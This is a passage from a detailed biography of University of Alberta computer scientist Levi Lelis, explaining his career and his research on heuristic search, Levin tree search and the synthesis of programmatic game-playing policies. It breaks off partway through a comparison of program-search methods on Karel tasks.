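# Levi Lelis: career and research, from heuristic search to programmatic policies

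## Education, posts and collaborators

Levi H. S. Lelis is a Brazilian computer scientist at the University of Alberta in Edmonton, Canada. He studies search algorithms, which look for a solution among more candidates than any computer could examine one by one. In his doctorate, he searched through states of a problem, such as the positions of a puzzle. He now searches mostly through computer programs, and his group looks for readable ones that play a game or control an agent. In *Levi Lelis*, a short biography on the conference-talk site Underline, he names heuristic search and machine learning as the tools for finding them.

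### Searching for actions and searching for programs

Suppose a robot has to reach a charging station on a ten-by-ten grid with walls on some squares. A state is everything about the situation that affects what can happen next, which here is just the robot's square. An action, such as a step north, changes one state into another. State-space search means finding a path, or sequence of actions, from the start state to a goal state, and often the shortest path.

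Without guidance, a search algorithm would try squares in every direction. A heuristic function estimates the remaining cost from a state to the goal. For the robot, this estimate can be the number of rows plus the number of columns between it and the charger, ignoring walls. If the charger is three rows and four columns away, the estimate is seven steps. Detours may make the real trip longer, but it can't be shorter. The algorithm can then start with the squares through which the whole trip looks shortest.

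A problem with only 100 states doesn't need such clever methods. But if the robot also has five identical boxes to push around the grid, the state has to include their positions. Ignoring walls, the robot can stand on any of 100 squares and the boxes can occupy the other 99 in about 71.5 million ways, giving roughly 7.2 billion states. This is close to the puzzle Sokoban. In 2019, Lelis and two Brazilian colleagues published a method for generating Sokoban starting positions.

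A sequence of moves only works from one starting position. A policy is more general because it specifies which action an agent takes, or how probable each action is, in every state. A neural policy is a neural network that combines the robot's coordinates with a large number of learned weights and outputs probabilities for the four moves. A programmatic policy is written as a computer program, for instance "if the square ahead is free, step forward; otherwise turn left". Anyone who reads that line can work out that in an empty room the robot will end up circling along the walls, and will miss a charger in the middle unless it lies on the robot's first straight run.

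Finding a good program is again a search through an enormous space. With only ten symbols, there are a trillion possible strings of twelve symbols. The grammar of the programming language excludes most of them, but the number of valid programs still multiplies as they get longer. Changing a single word can also alter everything the robot does, so there is no smooth path from a bad program to a better one. Gradient descent, the method of small repeated adjustments used to train neural networks, therefore does not suit the problem. The French version of *Levi H. S. Lelis*, a biography from CIFAR, the Canadian research organisation that funds his chair, describes this difficulty as the current focus of his work.

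### From Viçosa to Edmonton

Most of his career dates come from the September 2025 version of his own CV on Lattes, Brazil's national database of researchers, as reproduced in Escavador's *Levi Henrique Santana De Lelis*. He took his first degree, in computer science, at the Universidade Federal de Viçosa, in the state of Minas Gerais, between 2002 and 2006. He then completed a master's in electrical engineering at the Universidade Federal de Minas Gerais in 2007 under Antônio de Pádua Braga. It was on financial forecasting with semi-supervised learning, in which an algorithm learns from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. He also worked as a systems analyst for SYSMAP Solutions before leaving for Canada.

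Lelis started his doctorate at Alberta in 2008 but does not seem to have worked on search at first. His 2009 paper with Jörg Sander, a professor in the department, was still about semi-supervised learning, now applied to clustering. His papers on search begin in 2011. He finished in 2013 with a thesis about grouping similar states so that an algorithm can explore one from each group. The university library lists the thesis, *Cluster-and-Conquer*, under the name Santana de Lelis, with Robert Holte and Sandra Zilles as supervisors.

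That October he returned to Viçosa as a professor in the informatics department. His research there expanded from search to games, with work on generating levels for platform games, choosing background music for tabletop role-playing games, and controlling armies in strategy games. He kept up his ties with Alberta. Holte took part in his 2014–2016 project on choosing a search algorithm's settings automatically, and Lelis returned to Edmonton as a postdoctoral researcher in 2017 and 2018. He joined the Alberta faculty as an assistant professor in 2020.

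Lelis is almost certainly an associate professor now, the title listed in the University of Alberta's computing science directory in June 2026. Two other university pages listed him as an assistant professor, his individual entry, *Levi Santana de Lelis, PhD*, in April 2026 and *Amii Fellows* in June 2025, so the promotion was either recent or slow to reach every page. *Levi Lelis*, a profile by his research institute, Amii, lists him as "Professor", a higher rank. But Amii is probably using the word loosely, because it also uses it for his old job in Viçosa, where his formal grade was *professor adjunto*.

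Amii also describes him as on leave from Viçosa, as does the English version of CIFAR's *Levi H. S. Lelis*. This looks out of date. His CV lists the Viçosa post as ending in 2019 and the Alberta post as starting in 2020, both full-time with exclusive dedication, and CIFAR's more recent French text doesn't mention Viçosa.

### The Amii fellowship and the CIFAR chair

Amii, the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute, is one of Canada's three national AI institutes, along with Mila in Montreal and the Vector Institute in Toronto. Its fellows are mostly university professors who keep their university posts. Fellowships are separate from chairs, and some fellows, such as Holte, do not hold a chair.

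CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, set up the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs in 2017 as part of the country's national AI strategy, to bring AI researchers to Canada and keep those already there. Each chair comes with five years of dedicated funding, according to Brooks (2025), in *CIFAR welcomes new and renewed Canada CIFAR AI Chairs*. Davidson (2026), in *Government of Canada and CIFAR announce $24M investment in top AI Talent*, reports that the $24 million went to 42 new and renewed chairs, an average of about 570,000 Canadian dollars each, though Lelis's funding may differ. The programme then had 143 chairs in all.

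The grants mostly pay for people and time. In Brooks (2025), *Strengthening Canada's AI talent ecosystem*, Csaba Szepesvári, one of Lelis's colleagues at Alberta, mentions funding more postdoctoral researchers and letting students spend less time on teaching assistantships. Rupam Mahmood, also at Alberta, describes a paper that took four years, which short-term grants would not have covered. Sheila McIlraith of the University of Toronto, interviewed for Brooks (2025), *New and returning AI talent at CIFAR*, also mentions interns and access to computing facilities. The Montreal roboticist Liam Paull explains in Brooks (2025), *Advancing AI research in Canada*, that the funds are unrestricted, so a group can pursue an idea without first writing a proposal for it. This matters for work like program search, which is some distance from mainstream neural network research.

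CIFAR appointed Lelis to a chair in 2020, so a five-year term would have ended around 2025. It is unclear whether CIFAR has formally renewed his appointment. The renewed chairs it announced in April, July, October and December 2025 and in May 2026 included his collaborators Nathan Sturtevant, Michael Bowling and Sandra Zilles, but not Lelis. CIFAR still listed him as a chair in July 2026. The likeliest explanation is that his existing funding was extended. In May 2026 The Logic, a Canadian business news outlet, reported that all current chairs had funding until at least March 2027, and that CIFAR could renew those awards if the government extended the programme.

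### Students

Lelis names his Brazilian students and their topics on his CV, and one can follow his own change of interests through them.

Rubens Moraes wrote a master's thesis at Viçosa, finished in 2016, on action abstractions for real-time strategy games. In these games a player commands many units at once, and ten units with five possible actions each have almost ten million joint moves. An action abstraction reduces this number by letting the algorithm consider only some actions for each unit, for example those that a handful of simple scripts would pick. With two candidate actions per unit, 1,024 joint moves remain, but the best move may be among those excluded. In later work Moraes and Lelis restricted the actions of only some units. Moraes began a doctorate with Lelis in 2019, on writing game scripts in collaboration with people, and the two published a paper on searching for programmatic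 policies in 2024.

Julian Mariño wrote his master's thesis on generating game maps that people find visually pleasing. A 2015 paper he wrote with Lelis was nominated for best student paper at AIIDE, a conference on AI in digital entertainment. He went on to a doctorate at the Universidade de São Paulo, with Lelis as co-supervisor. In 2021 he was the first author of one of the group's early papers on strategies written as programs.

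Cleyton Silva studied under Lelis at three levels, from an undergraduate project on teaching ethics to robots through stories to a doctorate, begun in 2019, on using explanations to teach people strategies. Leandro Medeiros's master's project was about automatically writing game strategy manuals for people to read. Medeiros later led a paper on program sketches, which are incomplete programs that a search algorithm fills in. David Aleixo's master's project, from 2020, was about learning type systems for real-time planning. Type systems are the groupings of states that Lelis had used in his doctorate. By 2023 Aleixo too was publishing on program synthesis, and in June 2026 the University of Alberta listed him in its computing science directory.

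There is less evidence of whom Lelis supervised at Alberta, because the student lists on his CV end with those who started in 2020. One of them is Fatemeh Abdollahi, whose master's project was on machine teaching with reinforcement learning. She was the first author of a 2023 paper on improving existing programs by local search, which makes small changes and keeps the ones that help. Saqib Ameen also worked on that paper, and wrote another with Lelis on building programs from small pieces. Mahdi Alikhasi and Lelis published a method for extracting reusable behaviours from neural networks in 2024. Tales Carvalho, Kenneth Tjhia and Lelis compared two search spaces for programmatic policies. These joint papers show that Ameen, Alikhasi and Carvalho collaborated with Lelis, but don't prove that he supervised them.

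### Long-term collaborators, prizes and service

Holte and Zilles continued to publish with Lelis after his doctorate. In 2016, the three and other co-authors published a method for selecting which heuristic functions from a large collection a planning program should use. Roni Stern of Ben-Gurion University in Israel has worked with Lelis since 2011, at first on predicting a problem's solution cost before a solution is found. Lelis and Stern chaired the International Symposium on Combinatorial Search, the field's specialist meeting, in 2015.

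Laurent Orseau is Lelis's main collaborator on search guided by a learned policy, with four joint papers between 2018 and 2023. Nathan Sturtevant, a professor at Alberta, wrote with Lelis in 2014 about estimating the size of a search and was still publishing with him ten years later. Michael Bowling, also at Alberta, sat on Lelis's thesis committee and later joined Lelis and Silva in a study of whether a program can teach people about curling by justifying its decisions. Bowling and Sturtevant also worked on a 2022 experiment on the order in which people should learn puzzles from the video game *The Witness*.

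In 2018 Lelis placed first in the MicroRTS competition for game-playing programs and second in the International Planning Competition. MicroRTS is a small real-time strategy game made for research. Moraes used it in his work on action abstractions, and it later became one of the group's regular testing grounds for programmatic strategies. In the planning competition, general-purpose planners have to solve problems that their designers have not seen beforehand, so they need heuristic functions that they can construct from a formal description of the problem, rather than tricks for one game. Lelis had published on constructing such heuristics in 2017 with Santiago Franco, a former postdoctoral researcher of his at Viçosa.

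His other honours are mostly for reviewing papers. The journal *Artificial Intelligence* recognised his reviews in 2017. The International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) named him a distinguished member of its programme committee in 2018 and 2019, and the machine-learning conference NeurIPS gave him a reviewer award in 2021. CIFAR credits him with a best-paper award from IJCAI in 2023.

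## Heuristic search: grouping states and guiding search with learned policies

Lelis's 2013 thesis, *Cluster-and-Conquer*, is about saving effort by treating some states as interchangeable. In its opening example, an agent in the top right corner of a map needs a shortest path to a goal in the bottom left, with an obstacle in between. It can step first to location b or c, and the best paths through each are equally long. An agent that knew this could ignore c and plan only from b.

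A type system divides the states into such groups, called types. A Cluster-and-Conquer algorithm then explores one state of each type and assumes the others would have given the same result. States of one type should be equally far from the goal if the task is to find a path, and should lead to equal amounts of further searching if the task is to estimate how long a search will take.

Nobody knows the perfect grouping in advance, because finding it would mean solving the problem. Santana de Lelis approximates it with a heuristic function. The simplest version gives two states the same type if their estimated distances to the goal are equal, like all the squares that would be seven steps from the robot's charger if there were no walls. Finer versions also compare the estimates for states one or two actions away, which would separate a square in the open from one in a dead end.

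Type systems resemble abstractions, another standard tool in search, but have to meet fewer conditions. An abstraction is a simplified version of the problem that an algorithm can itself search. In the sliding puzzle with eight tiles, for example, one can make tiles 1, 2 and 3 indistinguishable and solve the resulting easier puzzle. An abstraction must keep goals as goals and can't increase the cost of any path, so its optimal solution cost never exceeds that of the original problem. A type system only sorts states, and there may be no sensible way to move from one type to another. Any abstraction can therefore serve as a type system, but not every type system is an abstraction.

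### Estimating the size of a search

A search algorithm builds a tree, with the start state at the root and a branch for each action. Expanding a node means generating the nodes one action below it. Much of the thesis concerns IDA*, which follows each branch until the cost so far plus the heuristic estimate exceeds a limit. If it hasn't reached the goal, it starts again with a higher limit. Searching may take a moment for one puzzle and centuries for another of the same kind, so it helps to know the tree's size beforehand, for instance when choosing between two heuristic functions.

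In 1975 Donald Knuth proposed walking down one random branch and assuming that the rest of the tree looks similar. This works badly for lopsided trees. P.-C. Chen later improved the method with stratified sampling, which keeps one node of each type at each level and weights it by the number of nodes it represents.

Suppose the root has three children. The first two belong to one type and have four and two children. The third belongs to another type and has one child. The tree ends there, so it has 1 + 3 + 7 = 11 nodes. The algorithm keeps one of the first two children at random and counts it twice. The estimate is 1 + 3 + (2 × 4) + 1 = 13 if it keeps the one with four children, and 1 + 3 + (2 × 2) + 1 = 9 if it keeps the one with two. Each happens half the time, so the average estimate is 11, the true size.

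Chen proved that the average over many runs approaches the true size even if the types are poor, as long as they only group nodes on the same level. Better types make individual runs more accurate. If the first two children had three children each, every run would give 11.

Chen's general-purpose types were based on the number of children a node has. Lelis used heuristic values instead, because IDA* abandons branches with high values sooner and the trees below them tend to be smaller. He compared the two on the sliding puzzle with 15 tiles. At the highest cost limit, Chen's types gave an average error of 36% after 5,000 runs and 2.8 seconds, while the heuristic types gave 23% after 50 runs and 0.8 seconds. With 24 tiles and a limit of 110 moves, IDA* needed about 90 hours to generate almost two trillion nodes. Stratified sampling estimated the number of nodes in 37 seconds, with an average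 error of 10%.

The thesis also improves a rival method that learns in advance how often each type leads to each other type. More detailed types sometimes made this method less accurate, because rare transitions distorted its predictions. Lelis improved its accuracy by ignoring the rarest transitions. For stratified sampling, Lelis added active sampling, which takes more samples from types whose subtrees have varied most in size so far. In the small tree above, an extra sample helps with the first two children but not the third.

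Branch and bound, another common search algorithm, is harder to predict. It keeps track of the best solution so far and skips every branch that can't beat it, so whether it explores a branch depends on what it has already found. Lelis's Two-Step Stratified Sampling samples the tree several times, stores the combined samples as a much smaller tree, and runs branch and bound on that. With one choice of settings, its estimates for 11 of 14 protein-structure problems were off by a factor of about four on average, after less than a tenth of the full search time. An existing method was off by a factor of more than 10²⁵ at that point. On the other three problems, the new method ran out of memory or took longer than the search itself.

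### Predicting solution costs and coping with weak heuristics

Sometimes only the cost of the best solution is needed, as when a construction company bidding for a contract has to name a price before it has to draw up a plan. The thesis contains the first two algorithms designed to predict the optimal cost without finding a solution. Bidirectional Stratified Sampling, which works better on large problems than the other, samples forwards from the start and backwards from the goal. Once the types at the two frontiers match over several consecutive levels, it adds the frontiers' distances from the start and the goal. It needs a single goal state and actions that it can reverse.

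Lelis used these predictions to train heuristic functions. A system called Bootstrap, which Lelis's supervisors had developed with Shahab Jabbari Arfaee, tries to solve a set of problems with a weak heuristic function, trains a better one on the solutions, and repeats. It spends much of its time on problems it can't yet solve. Lelis trained on predicted costs instead of solving the problems. For the 24-tile puzzle, learning time fell from almost 12 hours to 17 minutes, and for Rubik's Cube from two days to 53 minutes.

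On the cube, the faster method's solutions were 11.4% longer than optimal, compared with 4% for Bootstrap, but the search was almost four times faster. The method did poorly at first on the blocks world, a puzzle about restacking blocks. With 20 blocks, the new heuristic function solved only 10 of 50 test problems within an hour each. It performed well once Lelis trained it on the problems that Bootstrap had used, so the choice of training problems matters a great deal.

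Stratified Tree Search uses types to find solutions when only weak heuristics are available. At each level it keeps one node of every type, including types that look far from the goal. Beam search, a common alternative, keeps only the nodes with the best estimates, so it keeps the wrong ones when the estimates are poor. Santana de Lelis compared Stratified Tree Search with a variant of beam search on the 20-block puzzle, using a heuristic that only counted misplaced blocks. Stratified Tree Search took 15 seconds on average and its solutions were 2.4% longer than optimal, while the beam search variant took 32 seconds and its solutions were 86% longer.

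On the 24-tile puzzle, beam search found shorter solutions than Stratified Tree Search in about the same time. Its solutions were 7.5% longer than optimal, compared with 27.6% for Stratified Tree Search. Lelis suspected that Stratified Tree Search struggles when solutions are long. If it keeps a node on an optimal path with probability 0.99 at each level, the chance that it still has one is 74% after 30 levels and 37% after 100 levels, which is roughly the length of a solution to the 24-tile puzzle.

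Lelis notes in the thesis that neither the cost predictors nor Stratified Tree Search comes with a bound on how far its answer can be from the optimum. The size estimates for IDA* apply to a chosen cost limit, but nobody knows in advance at which limit IDA* will reach the goal. Lelis tried using predicted solution costs as the limit, but this didn't work because the tree grows exponentially with the limit, so even a small error in the predicted cost ruins the estimate. Predicting how much work IDA* needs to solve a particular puzzle remained an open problem.

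### Levin tree search

A policy's probability for a path is the product of its probabilities for the actions along that path. In *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (2018), Lelis and three DeepMind researchers, including Orseau and Lattimore, used these path probabilities to guide a search and to bound the number of nodes it expands.

The obvious rule, expanding the most probable path first, can fail. Suppose there are two first actions, each with probability 0.5, and the first leads into an endless corridor with only one way forward. Every path down the corridor keeps its probability of 0.5, so the search follows it forever and never tries a path of probability 0.25 on the other side, even if the goal is there.

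Levin tree search takes length into account as well. It always expands the node $n$ with the smallest value of

$$\frac{d(n)+1}{\pi(n)}$$

where $d(n)$ is the number of actions from the start and $\pi(n)$ is the probability of the path. Nodes in the corridor now become more expensive with every step, so the search eventually leaves it. The name comes from Leonid Levin, whose search method of 1973 also weighed probability against computation time.

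If the formula's value at the solution is $c$, the algorithm expands at most $c$ nodes. When the search reaches the solution, every node it has explored has a value of at most $c$, so a branch whose end has probability $p$ contains at most $c \times p$ nodes. The probabilities of the branch ends add up to at most 1, so all the branches together contain at most $c$ nodes.

A ten-step solution path has eleven nodes. If the policy gives each correct step a probability of 0.5, the whole path has probability $0.5^{10}$, or 1/1,024, and the bound is 11 × 1,024 = 11,264 expansions. If each correct step has probability 0.9, the path has probability $0.9^{10}$, about 0.349, and the bound is 11 / 0.349, or about 31.5. Orseau and colleagues originally counted the ten actions instead of the nodes, which gives bounds of 10,240 and about 28.7.

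The bound can overestimate the work. For example, if every state has two actions and the policy gives each a probability of 0.5, the whole tree down to the tenth level has only 2,047 nodes. The bound also doesn't solve the thesis's open problem of predicting the work for a particular puzzle, because the probability of the solution path is unknown until the path is found. It's more useful as a training target, because making the correct actions more probable lowers it.

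Orseau and colleagues tested Levin tree search on 1,000 Sokoban levels with four boxes each. Their policy was a neural network that could solve about 65% of levels in training without search. With search, it solved all 1,000, as did LAMA, a leading general-purpose planner that uses heuristic functions. Levin tree search expanded 6.6 million nodes in total, about twice as many as LAMA, but two levels account for the difference. On the other 998, it expanded 2.7 million nodes, compared with 3.1 million for LAMA. Across all 1,000 levels, its solutions averaged 40 moves, compared with 52 for LAMA.

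These totals count expansions rather than running time, and they exclude the network's 3.5 billion training steps. The levels that needed the most expansions were probably ones where the policy assigned a very low probability to a necessary move. When the team mixed 1% random choice into the policy, so that no move had a probability near zero, the total fell to 5 million.

### Combining a policy with a heuristic function

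Levin tree search judges a path only by the actions already on it. Orseau and Lelis (2021), in *Policy-Guided Heuristic Search with Guarantees*, added an estimate of what is still to come. In the simplest version, the search orders nodes by $(g+h)/\pi$, where $g$ is the cost so far and $h$ is the heuristic estimate of the remaining cost. This still makes unfinished paths look too cheap, because their probability will go on shrinking. A second version, PHS*, assumes that it will shrink at the same rate as before:

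$$\frac{g(n)+h(n)}{\pi(n)^{\,1+h(n)/g(n)}}$$

Suppose the search is five steps along a path, each step has probability 0.5, and the heuristic function predicts five more steps. If each step counts as 1, the simple version divides the total of 10 by the path's probability so far, 1/32, which gives 10 × 32 = 320. PHS* squares that probability before dividing, which gives 10 × 1,024 = 10,240. This is the value the path will have at the goal if it takes five more steps, each also with probability 0.5.

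If the heuristic function never overestimates, the simple version has a bound at least as good as the policy's alone. PHS* lacks this guarantee, and a bad heuristic function can make its bound worse. Orseau and Lelis also proved that for any policy there are problems on which every search algorithm needs almost as many expansions as the policy's bound allows. Those problems are worst cases, but the bound isn't hopelessly loose on simple trees either. For a solution ten levels down a tree with two equally probable actions per state, a lower bound in *Levin Tree Search with Context Models* (2023) is about 930 expansions, close to the 1,023 nodes above that level.

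In their experiments, Orseau and Lelis again used Bootstrap to train the policy and the heuristic function from scratch. Each solution raised the probability of the actions in it, and the increase was larger when the search had expanded more nodes. Each algorithm trained for seven days and was then tested on 1,000 new problems from each of three puzzles. The comparison included A*, which orders nodes by $g+h$, weighted A*, which gives $h$ more influence, and PUCT, the search algorithm in the Go program AlphaGo. The table gives the number of problems solved, with the average number of expansions per solved problem in brackets.

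| Algorithm | Guide | Sokoban | *The Witness* | 24-tile puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHS* | policy and heuristic | 1,000 (1,522) | 1,000 (782) | 1,000 (2,867) |
| Levin tree search | policy | 1,000 (2,640) | 1,000 (520) | 9 (39,006) |
| Weighted A* | heuristic | 1,000 (3,729) | 999 (18,345) | 1,000 (1,990) |
| A* | heuristic | 995 (8,697) | 878 (9,022) | 3 (34,146) |
| PUCT | policy and heuristic | 229 (10,021) | 1,000 (4,212) | 0 |

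PHS* was the only algorithm to solve every problem, though weighted A* missed only one. The stronger argument for PHS* is that it was never very slow. Weighted A* needed 23 times as many expansions as PHS* on *The Witness*, where a useful heuristic function seems hard to learn, and Levin tree search solved almost none of the sliding-tile puzzles. But weighted A* was the best choice on the sliding-tile puzzles, where it needed fewer expansions than PHS* and its solutions averaged 130 moves instead of 224. Neither PHS* nor Levin tree search aims for the shortest solution.

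### Learning from failed searches

Later work has changed both the training and the search. *Levin Tree Search with Context Models* trains the policy to directly minimise the sum of the upper bounds for the training problems. *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (2024) also builds on the 2018 algorithm.

Bootstrap still had the weakness that Lelis had pointed out in his thesis. It learns only from the problems it solves, and an untrained policy solves very few. In *Subgoal-Guided Policy Heuristic Search with Learned Subgoals*, Tuero, Buro and Lelis (2025) showed how a policy can also learn from searches that never reach the goal, using the routes they found between many other states.

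After a failed search, their method groups the states it has visited into clusters with many connections inside and few between them. It picks a state in one cluster and a state in a neighbouring one, and treats the second as a subgoal. The route between them becomes a training example for a low-level policy, which learns how to reach a given subgoal. Another neural network learns to propose subgoals for new states. This method also groups states, but by the connections between them rather than by heuristic values, and it doesn't discard the other members of each group.

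During a search, a high-level policy assigns a weight to each proposed subgoal. Suppose it gives two subgoals weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and the low-level policy assigns pushing a box left a probability of 0.8 for the first subgoal and 0.1 for the second. The combined probability of pushing left is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59. Levin tree search or PHS* then uses these combined probabilities as its policy.

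The search still proceeds one action at a time. An earlier method, HIPS-ε, moves from subgoal to subgoal, and may be unable to reach a subgoal if the network proposes an impossible state. In the new method, a bad proposal only makes the policy less helpful. Tuero and colleagues found that their method needed substantially fewer expansions than other searches trained with Bootstrap to learn good policies, and could learn to solve kinds of problems that HIPS-ε could not. But failed searches train only the low-level policy and the network that proposes subgoals. The high-level policy and the heuristic function still learn from solutions, so the training set has to include some problems that the search can solve early on.

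## Programmatic policies: how the programs are found

Lelis and his students began working on programmatic policies through their research on real-time strategy games, where a planning algorithm has a fraction of a second to choose among a huge number of joint moves. To reduce the number of options, researchers usually used an action abstraction based on a few hand-written scripts.

In *Asymmetric Action Abstractions for Multi-Unit Control in Adversarial Real-Time Games*, Moraes and Lelis (2017) simulated StarCraft battles with up to 56 units a side and 40 milliseconds per decision. They limited most units to moves chosen by two scripts but let a few choose from all their legal moves. One script has units attack without dealing more damage than needed to destroy the target, and the other has them attack and then back away. With ten units that have five possible actions each, letting four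 choose freely and giving the other six a choice of two scripts results in 5⁴ × 2⁶ = 40,000 joint moves.

Their algorithms first give every unit a scripted move. If time remains, they keep those moves for most units and search all the options for the rest. One of them builds on a 2017 algorithm by Lelis, which used the type systems from his thesis. It gave the same script to all units of one type, such as badly damaged ones. The new version won 92% of its matches against the old one when it searched all the options for four units that were close to destruction or did a lot of damage.

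The extra round of search, rather than the extra moves, could have explained this, so Moraes and Lelis also built a version that ran the second search over scripted moves only. The version with free units beat it in 75% to 94% of matches, depending on the battle. For another algorithm they extended the same way, the advantage nearly vanished when both armies consisted of a single kind of close-combat unit.

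People still had to write the scripts by hand. Mariño (2019), in *Learning Strategies for Real-Time Strategy Games with Genetic Programming*, began generating them automatically. Mariño, Moraes and colleagues (2021), in *Programmatic Strategies for Real-Time Strategy Games*, generated complete strategies for MicroRTS and compared them with strategies they had hired four professional programmers to write. The generated programs could beat search algorithms and were competitive with the programmers' work, though four programmers are a small sample. A finished program also has an advantage in a fast game because it doesn't need to search before every move.

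### A language for policies

A domain-specific language is a small programming language for one kind of problem. Its grammar determines which programs exist, and so which policies a search can find. Carvalho, Tjhia and Lelis (2024), in *Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies*, used a language for Karel, a robot that moves around a grid and handles markers. Slightly simplified, its grammar is:

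```
Program   → Statement
Statement → while Condition: Statement
          | if Condition: Statement
          | if Condition: Statement else: Statement
          | repeat Number times: Statement
          | Statement; Statement
          | Action
Condition → Sensor | not Sensor
Sensor    → front clear | left clear | right clear
          | marker here | no marker here
Action    → move | turn left | turn right
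          | put marker | pick marker
Number    → 0 | 1 | ... | 19
```

The capitalised words are placeholders, and each rule lists what can replace one of them. For example, "Program" can become "if Condition: Statement", then "if marker here: Statement", and finally "if marker here: pick marker". The program is complete when no placeholders remain.

Karel can sense whether the squares in front and to either side are free, and whether there is a marker on its own square. It doesn't know its coordinates and can't see markers elsewhere. In a task called Seeder, it has to put one marker on every square of an empty eight-by-eight grid. One of the algorithms that Carvalho and colleagues tested found this solution:

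```
while no marker here:
    put marker
    move
    move
    while marker here:
        turn right
        move
```

Suppose that, partway through the task, the robot is on an empty square facing east, and a marker it put down earlier is two squares ahead. It puts down another marker and moves twice, which brings it to the earlier one. The inner loop makes it turn right and move one square south. If that square is empty, the inner loop ends and the outer loop begins again, so the robot puts down a marker and moves two squares further south.

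The language has no variables, so the robot's only memory is its place in the program. After the first of the two moves, it always moves again, whether or not it is on a marker, and it checks for a marker only after the second.

Others had the idea of looking for such programs before Lelis. In 2018, Abhinav Verma and colleagues introduced programmatically interpretable reinforcement learning, which uses rewards and trial and error to learn policies that people can read. They first trained a neural policy and then used its actions to guide the search for a program. In *Show Me the Way! Bilevel Search for Synthesizing Programmatic Strategies*, Aleixo and Lelis mention a drawback of such imitation: the language may not contain any program that behaves like the network. Most of the Lelis group's methods do not use a neural teacher.

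### Changing a program piece by piece

Gradient descent doesn't work for a language like Karel's, because there is nothing halfway between "turn left" and "turn right".

Gradient descent can find programs in some simpler languages. Spyros Orfanos and Lelis used one such language in 2023, with networks made of ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise, which is an if-then-else statement, so one can write out the trained network as a program. This method doesn't produce programs with loops like Karel's.

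For those, the group mostly uses local search. In the version that Carvalho and colleagues tested, hill climbing, it works like this:

1. Draw a random program by applying the grammar's rules until no placeholders remain.
2. Make 250 variants. For each, delete a randomly chosen part of the program and grow a random replacement from the grammar.
3. Run every variant from the same set of starting positions and calculate its average return, the total reward it collects.
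4. If the best variant beats the current program, continue from it at step 2. Otherwise, start again with a new random program.

The algorithm stores a program as a syntax tree, in which each statement branches into its parts. This structure guarantees that any replacement is syntactically valid. In the Seeder program, the algorithm could replace the action "turn right" with "turn left", or the whole inner loop with a different statement, but it would not put an action where a condition belongs.

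Hill climbing gets stuck when every change in reach makes things worse. Simulated annealing, which the group used in some earlier papers, sometimes accepts a worse program $p'$ in place of the current program $p$. The probability is

$$\min\left(1,\ e^{\beta(\Psi(p')-\Psi(p))/T}\right)$$

where $\Psi$ is a program's score, $\beta$ is a constant and $T$ is a "temperature" that falls during the search. Medeiros, Aleixo and Lelis (2022), in *What can we Learn Even From the Weakest?*, set $\beta$ to 200 and lowered $T$ from 100 to 1. At first, the search accepts a program that wins ten percentage points fewer games with a probability of about 82%. By the end it practically never does.

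### When the score depends on the opponent

In a two-player game, a program can only be scored against an opponent. The simplest way to choose opponents is iterated best response, which finds a program that beats an arbitrary opponent, then one that beats that program, and so on. In *Choosing Well Your Opponents*, Moraes, Aleixo and colleagues (2023) used a game in which rangers defend the gates of a park against poachers to show how this method can cycle.

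Suppose there are two gates and the rangers' first program defends gate 2. The poachers' best response is to attack gate 1, so the rangers switch to defending gate 1. The poachers then attack gate 2, and the rangers go back to defending gate 2. Defending both gates would always win, but the search can keep alternating like this without ever finding a program that does so.

Fictitious play avoids this cycle by testing each new program against all earlier opponents. Once one poacher program attacks gate 1 and another attacks gate 2, a new program must defend both gates to beat them all. However, each evaluation takes more games, many of them against opponents that no longer provide useful information for the search.

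Local Learner, an algorithm by Moraes and colleagues, keeps only the useful opponents. While it searches for a poacher program, it records which ranger programs beat which attacks. A ranger program that defends gates 1 and 2 beats every attack that one defending only gate 2 can beat, so the algorithm drops the gate 2 program. If a later poacher program loses to a dropped opponent, the algorithm brings that opponent back and repeats the search.

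Moraes and colleagues ran a simulated MicroRTS tournament on seven maps, counting a draw as half a win. Local Learner's programs had an average winning rate of 72%, compared with 63% for fictitious play and 46% for iterated best response. Mayari and COAC, human-written programs that had won the two latest competitions, reached 62% and 43%. The synthesized programs had some advantage because each method entered the best of eight programs from separate runs.

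Even with better opponents, the search has nothing to guide it at the start, because almost every program loses every game, and so do nearly all its variants. Medeiros and colleagues got around this by having the search first look for programs that imitate another player, even a terrible one. They tested the method on Can't Stop, a dice game in which a player can bank the progress made in a turn or roll again and risk losing it.

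Their example player chose at random and won only 2.8% of its games against the program they wanted to beat. But it sometimes stopped, so it kept some of its progress. To end up with a similar board, a program also has to decide when to stop, for instance by adding up a score for each of its pieces. A first search found programs with roughly this structure, called a sketch, and a second search improved them by playing them against the program to beat. With simulated annealing, this produced programs that won more than half their games. The same search without a sketch did not achieve this in two days.

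In the first search, imitating a player's final boards worked better than imitating individual actions, because a program that never stops still matches most of a good player's actions. In MicroRTS, search with sketches found programs that beat COAC on all four maps, including large ones where search without sketches always failed. But these programs had trained against COAC, so the result doesn't show that they would do well against other opponents.

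In 2023, Aleixo and Lelis found another way to distinguish between losing programs. Their bilevel search looks simultaneously for programs and for a promising combination of game features, such as how many units of each kind to train and how many resources to collect. When two programs do equally well against the opponent, the search prefers the one whose games come closer to the combination it is currently targeting. It tries a combination more often if that combination tends to lead to wins.

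The method also keeps a library of all the programs it has tried and starts each new search from the one closest to the target features. One version carried this library from one map to another. In a tournament of 24 players on three maps, the method's two variants had win rates of 89% and 88%, ahead of COAC at 77% and Mayari at 74%. Similar searches without features or a library had win rates of about 65%. The synthesized entrants had a separate program for each starting position on each map, which probably made their task easier. A person still had to choose the features.

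### Searching programs or searching vectors

Other researchers had tried to avoid searching the rough landscape of programs. LEAPS, from 2021, trains one neural network to turn each Karel program into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and another to turn vectors back into programs. It arranges the vectors so that nearby vectors should decode to programs that behave similarly. The search then adjusts the numbers instead of editing the program. HPRL, from 2023, extends LEAPS so that it can build programs unlike those in its training data.

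Carvalho and colleagues suspected that this did not make the search easier. They compared both systems with plain hill climbing over programs, on the ten Karel tasks that the systems' creators had used. They also wrote a stronger algorithm, CEBS, for searching the vectors, so that a weak algorithm would not put the learned space at a disadvantage. Each method could evaluate up to a million programs per run. They ran hill climbing and CEBS 32 times on each task and used the published results for LEAPS and HPRL.

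On the six easier tasks, hill climbing, CEBS and HPRL all earned the maximum return of 1. The average returns on the four harder tasks were:

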